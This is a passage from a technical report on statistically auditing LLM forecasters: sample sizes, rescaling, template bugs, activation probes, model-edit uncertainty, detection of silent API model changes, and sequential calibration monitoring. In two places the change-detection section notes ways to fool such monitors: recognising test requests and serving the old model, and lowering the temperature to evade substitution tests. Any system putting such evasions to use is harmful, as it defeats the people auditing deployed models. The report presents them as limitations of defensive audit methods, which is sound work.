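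Resampling by independent unit is easiest to explain with Fafuła's weekly share forecasts. The analyst draws 18 weeks at random from the 18 in the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Drawing single decisions would make the interval too narrow. If $m$ decisions in a week have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain as much information as

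$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 60 decisions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 15. Asking each question more often doesn't solve this, because it steadies the answers without adding any questions.

### How many questions the audit needs

For a test at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size $\delta$), the number of independent questions is

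$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions. If the change in stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, 71 questions reveal a 5-point shift. The test needs no outcomes, so an organisation can run it as soon as it receives the new version. The 0.15 is an assumption to check in the pilot, because a standard deviation of 0.30 would raise the number to 283.

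Accuracy is much noisier than confidence because each answer is either right or wrong. If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, detecting a 5-point change from 60% takes about 1,500 questions per version.

Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. As Kübler and colleagues explain, only the questions that exactly one version gets right contribute to the difference in accuracy. If only the old version is right on $b$ of $n$ questions and only the new version is right on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$. When the two are equally accurate, the variance of this difference is $f/n$, where $f$ is the share of questions that only one version gets right. With $f$ at 10%, about 310 questions are enough to detect a 5-point change. If the versions' errors were unrelated, $f$ would be 48% and the number needed would return to 1,500.

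A high $f$ does not by itself mean that a model is damaged. In the same tests, one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B differed from the original on 9.0% of 25,282 questions and was 0.79 points less accurate, a drop far larger than chance would explain. Another compressed version differed on 8.7% and was no less accurate than the original.

| What the audit should establish | Assumption | Questions |
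|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence changed by 5 points | Standard deviation of differences 0.15 | 71 |
| Accuracy changed by 5 points, separate questions | Starting accuracy 60% | About 1,500 per version |
| Accuracy changed by 5 points, same questions | Versions differ on 10% | About 310 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy changed by 5 points | Both paired assumptions above, changes uncorrelated | About 390 |
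| Accuracy is the same to within 5 points | Versions differ on 10%, no true change | About 340 |
| Accuracy is the same to within 2 points | Versions differ on 10%, no true change | About 2,140 |

An audit with 71 questions can therefore show that confidence rose without showing whether accuracy also rose. Researchers often write "accuracy did not change" when they mean that a test found no significant difference. If an advisor gets the same score on 400 questions before and after a change, but 10% of its answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy still runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 3.

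An equivalence test treats accuracy as changed unless the data show otherwise, which is the reverse of the usual test. The organisation first chooses a margin, such as 2 points, within which it would regard accuracy as unchanged. It then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside that margin, which would rule out both a larger fall and a larger rise. A small sample easily passes the usual test but fails this one because its interval is too wide.

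The test in the fourth row of the table is often the better choice because it measures a confidence shift directly. For each question, the analyst subtracts the change in correctness from the change in confidence, then averages the results. The analyst doesn't have to show separately that accuracy stayed the same. However, the test requires known outcomes, and because it averages signed gaps, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

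Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, and the score never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping such questions is reasonable when testing for a loss of accuracy, but it would distort a calibration test because the remaining questions would no longer resemble the ones users ask.

### Which shifts rescaling can repair

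Once outcomes are known, the two constants of Platt scaling describe much of the change in the advisor's probabilities. The slope multiplies the log-odds of each stated probability, and the intercept shifts the result up or down. A calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Applying the fitted constants to the advisor's probabilities also corrects the error they measure. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses the slope and intercept to monitor models that predict early mortgage repayment, in a form that goes back to the statistician David Cox.

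Suppose the favourable outcome happens in 70% of one group of cases and 30% of another group of equal size.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Intercept | Slope | Forecasts after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 1 | 70% and 30% |
| 86% and 54% | −1 | 1 | 70% and 30% |
| 85% and 15% | 0 | 0.49 | 70% and 30% |
| 70% or 30%, assigned at random | 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% |

The second forecaster is too optimistic and the third is overconfident, and rescaling repairs both completely. The last has lost its discrimination. Rescaling makes it calibrated, but only by giving every case the same forecast. (If the probability is instead the advisor's confidence in its own answer, a negative intercept also indicates overconfidence.)

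A low slope can result from exaggerated confidence or from lost discrimination. Doubling every log-odds value halves the slope but doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, whereas lost discrimination lowers both the slope and the AUROC. However, AUROC also changes when the mix of cases changes. Xu resampled 12 years of mortgage outcomes with the slope held constant and reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in one model's AUROC. A one-month drop in an advisor's AUROC may therefore reflect an unusual set of questions.

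The analyst should also fit the intercept and slope together. When Xu fixed the intercept at its old value, the estimated slope had a correlation of −0.96 with changes in the intercept, so a shift in the overall level looked like a change in slope.

A straight-line correction doesn't fit every calibration error. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecasting model that was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% and 44% of the time when it stated 75%, but was nearly calibrated below 50%. A line fitted through the first two points in log-odds would turn a stated 50% into about 26%, making worse the forecasts that needed little correction. A flexible curve that preserves the order of the forecasts would fit better, but it needs more data.

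Rescaling also does not change the advisor's wording, choices or risk appetite. The organisation should fit the correction on one set of resolved questions, test it on another, and refit it whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Two software faults that looked like findings

A paired comparison measures everything that differs between the two versions, including the software around them. Fafuła ran into this problem twice.

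The first fault was in a pilot study. To save memory, developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers in a coarser format. Both models in the pilot used a 4-bit format, but different tools had converted them. The pilot appeared to show that removing refusals also removed doubt, because the edited model's low-confidence answers disappeared. Fafuła then repeated the comparison with both models in the 16-bit format their publishers had released. This time, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original.

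In the pilot, the model also gave inconsistent answers in 45% of cases when asked five times, compared with 5–9% in the clean study. Fafuła attributes the higher rate to the number format and a more complex prompt. The pilot also had a patched chat template and other changes, so the overturned result can't be attributed to the number format alone.

The second fault, in the main study, was the outdated chat template that came with the edited Gemma. A chat template is a short program that turns instructions and messages into the single text the model receives. The outdated one wrapped the instructions in brackets and quotation marks and replaced line breaks with the characters that represent them in code. The original and edited models therefore received different prompts, although Fafuła had supplied the same one to both.

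Fafuła found this by checking the final text token by token against the logged token counts, then discarded all of the edited Gemma's decisions and collected them again with the original template. The edited Qwen also had a different template file, but it produced the same text, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases. Comparing template files would have raised a false alarm there, so it is better to compare the text itself. Token counts alone are a weaker check, because two different texts can have the same length.

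Serving software can cause larger errors. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug in the first program. An organisation that runs its own models can avoid many such errors by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, settings and final text for each version. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the final text.

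### Probes that read a forecaster's internal state

An organisation with access to a model's weights can also measure the model's confidence without asking for it. Sarfati and colleagues, from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, trained a probe on the internal activity of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The probe learned from resolved questions to predict whether the model's answer would be right, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

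On 302 new questions with ten forecasts each, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Their AUROCs were nearly identical (0.756 and 0.758), so the probe was better calibrated but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated confidence might have achieved much of the same improvement in calibration. A mathematics test did include this rescaling, on a model trained to report its confidence. There, the rescaled confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best measure.

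Probes may be more useful for finding influences that the model doesn't mention. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two ordinary runs, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

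If the model drafts its answer while reasoning, the probe may respond to that text rather than to a separate signal of confidence. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC was about 0.10 higher than that of stated confidence. Only 423 of 2,960 forecasts had a usable stated confidence and no drafted answer in the reasoning, and on these the advantage was 0.055, with an interval that included zero. The probe's calibration was also worse on questions from a different news source, with an ECE of 0.140.

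In before-and-after comparisons, a probe trained on the old version may also be inaccurate on the new one if post-training or an edit has rearranged the internal activity. A change in the probe's output could then mean either that confidence changed or that the probe is outdated. The only way to tell is to check the new version's answers to questions whose outcomes are known.

### Uncertainty tests for edited models

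The usual tests of a factual edit check whether the model gives the new fact and preserves unrelated ones, often by looking only at the first token of the answer. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit about the basketball player Klay Thompson that passed these tests. When asked about his teammate Stephen Curry, the edited model began correctly but then described Curry winning a championship with the wrong team.

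Their test asks each question in several paraphrases and samples several answers to each. It averages two kinds of variation, one between answers to the same wording and one between wordings, into a total uncertainty $U$. The result is the relative growth after the edit:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{post}} - U_{\text{pre}}}{U_{\text{pre}}}$$

Uncertainty grew in every combination of model, method and dataset, by 12% to 87%. One of the methods, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Uncertainty still grew by 16% to 79% with IKE, so some of the growth may come from conflict between the new fact and what the model had already learned, rather than from damage to the weights.

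Gu and colleagues checked $\Delta U$, their measure of growth in uncertainty, against human ratings on 20 main questions and related probes, and concluded that the two agree. ROME had the largest growth in uncertainty and the lowest ratings after editing, but its ratings were also the lowest before editing. Ratings fell most under MEMIT, by an average of about 0.68 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.60 for ROME. With only three methods, these results are weak support for using $\Delta U$ to rank them.

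The result also depends on which paraphrases the tester chooses, as the researchers acknowledge. Because $\Delta U$ is a ratio, a tiny increase looks large when the original uncertainty was close to zero. The measure would also miss many confidence shifts. After Fafuła's edits, stated confidence and optimism changed but repeated calls were about as stable as before, so a test based on repetition would have shown almost no change.

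### Silent changes behind an interface

An organisation that rents a model may not know there is a new version to audit. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect changes. They send the letter "x" and request one token of output along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they average them over several requests and measure the distance between the averages from two periods. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the periods many times. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the observed one, the model has probably changed.

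Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed the details. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model.

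The same group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It searches for short inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. In 23 days of checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one. In a larger survey, the method found no suitable inputs on about a fifth of the endpoints, and it can't work where the provider hides the reasoning that comes before the answer.

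Neither alarm distinguishes a new model from new hardware or a new hidden prompt, and neither measures confidence. The organisation should use them to decide when to repeat the paired audit.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is difficult to test for because honest providers choose different temperatures, penalties and hidden prompts, so no single distribution of replies is correct. A test calibrated to one set-up raises false alarms on others, and a threshold loose enough to avoid false alarms on all of them may detect nothing. With such a threshold, two existing tests had no power to detect a 10% substitution in 200 requests.

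*API-TAIL* (2026) first finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that remain very improbable under the advertised model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it almost never detected an older model of the same size and family, even at a 25% substitution. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights. Because the method adjusts for temperature by design, it would miss a lowered temperature, which is one of the simplest ways to make a model's repeated answers agree more often.

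### Monitoring calibration after deployment

After deployment, outcomes arrive a few at a time, and an organisation will want to check them as they come. An ordinary p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance, so checking early invalidates the test (*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, 2026). Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that if the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain even when the model is stable.

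*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) solves this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from each outcome, with an average of at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. The monitor multiplies the e-values together:

$$e_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} E_i, \qquad P\left(\sup_t e_t \ge \frac{1}{a}\right) \le a$$

The second expression, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that a calibrated forecaster's product ever reaches $1/a$. If the alarm goes off when the product reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks.

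If an advisor states 90% on every forecast and the organisation suspects that the true figure is 60%, each right forecast multiplies the product by $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ and each wrong one by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. If 90% is correct, the average factor is $0.9 \times 0.67 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1$, as the rule requires. After six right forecasts and four wrong ones, the product is 22.5, which is high enough to trigger an alarm.

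That figure is also the ratio between what the two clients in the staking example had left after ten rounds. The two ratios are equal because a client who follows the Kelly rule multiplies their funds by $2p$ after a win and $2(1-p)$ after a loss. For such a client, evidence against the advisor accumulates only as fast as the losses do. Smaller exaggerations take much longer to detect. If the advisor states 65% when the truth is 60%, the product takes about 560 forecasts to reach 20, even if the organisation has guessed the true figure.

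Long-range forecasts can overlap. If an advisor makes weekly forecasts about events three months away, many are pending at once and a single surprise can affect them all. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple product is invalid in this case, and that correcting it can severely reduce the test's power. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes one correction, which splits the forecasts into sequences, with the forecasts in each spaced far enough apart, and averages the sequences' products. Each sequence contains only a fraction of the evidence.

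A rising product also doesn't show what kind of miscalibration has occurred. Farran's monitor estimates when the change began, but it was much slower to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input. If an advisor became overconfident only about pension questions, the monitor might therefore take a long time to detect it.

Xu's monitor splits each month's data to separate changes in the overall level (the intercept) from changes in the slope. The number of loans repaid early shows whether the level is wrong. Given that number, which loans were repaid early depends on the slope but not on the intercept. The organisation adjusts the intercept if the level alarm sounds and reviews the model if the slope falls too far.

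In a test that began in January 2016, the level alarm first sounded in January 2018, both for a model frozen in 2015 and for one that Xu retrained every January. The alarm for a slope below a fixed limit never sounded. A more sensitive rule, for any change in slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. This rule guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average.

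Xu had 20,000 loans a month, and most organisations will see far fewer forecasts resolved. The method also assumes that outcomes within a month are independent once the overall level is known, which is doubtful for forecasts about one industry or one election. Organisations with few outcomes can at least rerun the frozen questions each month to see whether stated confidence has moved.
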